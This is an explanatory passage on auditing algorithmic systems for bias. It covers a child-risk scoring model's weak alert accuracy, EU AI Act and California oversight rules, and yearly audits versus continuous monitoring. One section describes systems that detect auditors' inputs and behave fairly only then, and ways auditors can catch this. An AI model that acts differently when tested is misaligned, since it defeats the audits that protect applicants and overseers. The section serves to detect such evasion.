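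Sometimes the owner refuses access. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records, but could not get access and published its method instead. In other cases, the auditors finish but nobody publishes the result. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a Latin American model that scores 3.9 million children to help local offices find those at risk. Its developers considered five outcomes for it to predict and chose entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict that best. As a result, a child who suffered serious harm but never came to the authorities' attention could be counted as unharmed.

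The developers advertised an AUROC of 0.94, but at the alert threshold the model missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. About 3 in 1,000 children are separated, and the system issues alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. Among 100,000 children, it would issue 5,000 alerts and catch 219 of the 300 separations. Only about 4% of the alerts would concern a child who is later separated.

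The developers had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training and test data, yet the system scored them every month. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, and the auditors don't know whether anyone followed their advice. As Diakopoulos (2026) puts it in *Auditing AI Behavior*, an audit produces information that other people still have to use.

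### Passing by behaving well during the audit

A dishonest owner can pass an audit with a system that detects the auditor's inputs and treats only those fairly. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. A hiring tool could detect the auditor's account, a published test set or a batch of applications that differ only in the name. A model could also pass an audit but remain unfair in use without any intent to cheat, if developers keep adjusting it until it does well on a test set they know.

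Diakopoulos distinguishes three levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's code and internal parameters, and "outside-the-box" access adds information such as the training data. Black-box access gives the weakest protection against an owner who detects the audit and falsifies the answers. Auditors can reduce this risk by sending realistic applications from ordinary accounts at irregular times, and by using bias probes that tolerate some falsified answers. White-box access might reveal the code that detects auditors, but the owner could show the auditor one model and use another.

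To check that the owner submitted the model actually in use, the auditor can pick past decisions at random from the owner's records and rerun them on the submitted model. If the real system had decided 5% of cases differently, a sample of 100 would include at least one mismatch 99.4% of the time. If every decision matches, the submitted model is very probably the one in use, and the auditor can test it for bias. This works only if the same input always gives the same output, as it does with the pymetrics models. With a language model whose answers vary, the auditor would have to compare rates over many runs.

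The owner could also falsify the records. An auditor can check them against the decisions that applicants received, if enough applicants are willing to share theirs. Even if the records are accurate, the owner can offer only the months that make the system look best, so the auditor should choose the period before seeing any results.

### Duties in the European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties about bias on providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and judging creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people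 will use the system. If a provider expected farm workers to apply for loans, a lending model trained only on people with monthly salaries would be hard to defend under this rule.

Checking for bias often requires the data that European privacy law protects most strictly, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use this data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends.

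After the sale, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and report risks to the provider. This is closer to continuous monitoring than New York's yearly audit. But the Act doesn't specify a fairness measure, which groups to compare or the largest gap allowed between them, so two providers could monitor their systems for different things.

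The original text of the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, partly because technical standards were not ready. The original date may therefore no longer apply, and a company should check the Act as amended. One of the planned standards, prEN 18283 on managing bias, is a draft, as "pr" indicates. Once the EU has listed a finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties it covers, but following a draft gives no such protection.

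In California, the debate has been about the auditors themselves. *California creates independent AI auditors* (Belsky, 2026) reported in October on two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, meant to create independent oversight of AI systems used in workplaces. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would originally have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. According to the article's headline, California "creates" the auditors, but according to its summary, the state is only "moving to create" oversight, so employers should check both bills in the state's legislative record before relying on them.

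### Yearly audits or continuous monitoring

If a gap between groups can open at any time, a yearly audit will begin an average of six months after it opens, and will miss it if the auditor reuses last year's data. Monitoring can detect the gap sooner. Calculating the gap takes almost no computation, but someone has to collect outcomes and group membership, protect those data and investigate each alarm.

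Suppose adding a monitor to the lender's yearly audit costs $60,000 a year, and a fault makes 50 new borrowers a month overpay by $400 each. Every month of delay costs borrowers $20,000. If the audit finds the fault after six months and the monitor after one, the monitor saves them $100,000, so it is worth its cost if such faults occur more often than about once every 20 months. But the lender pays for the monitor and the borrowers get most of the benefit. A lender that considers only its own costs may not buy one, which is an argument for a legal duty.

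The case for daily monitoring is weaker for small groups. With five new cases a month, even a gap of 20 points takes more than a year to detect, so checking every day gains little over checking once a year. A monitor also tracks only the outcome and groups it was set up to track. An outside auditor can reconsider those choices, and should do so on a fixed date and whenever the model changes or a new kind of applicant arrives.

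Inexpensive changes could also make a yearly audit duty more useful. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. If the audits also gave results for each position and the number of people with missing records whom the tool recommended, job applicants could see whether the figures covered the job they wanted, and researchers could compare one year with the next.
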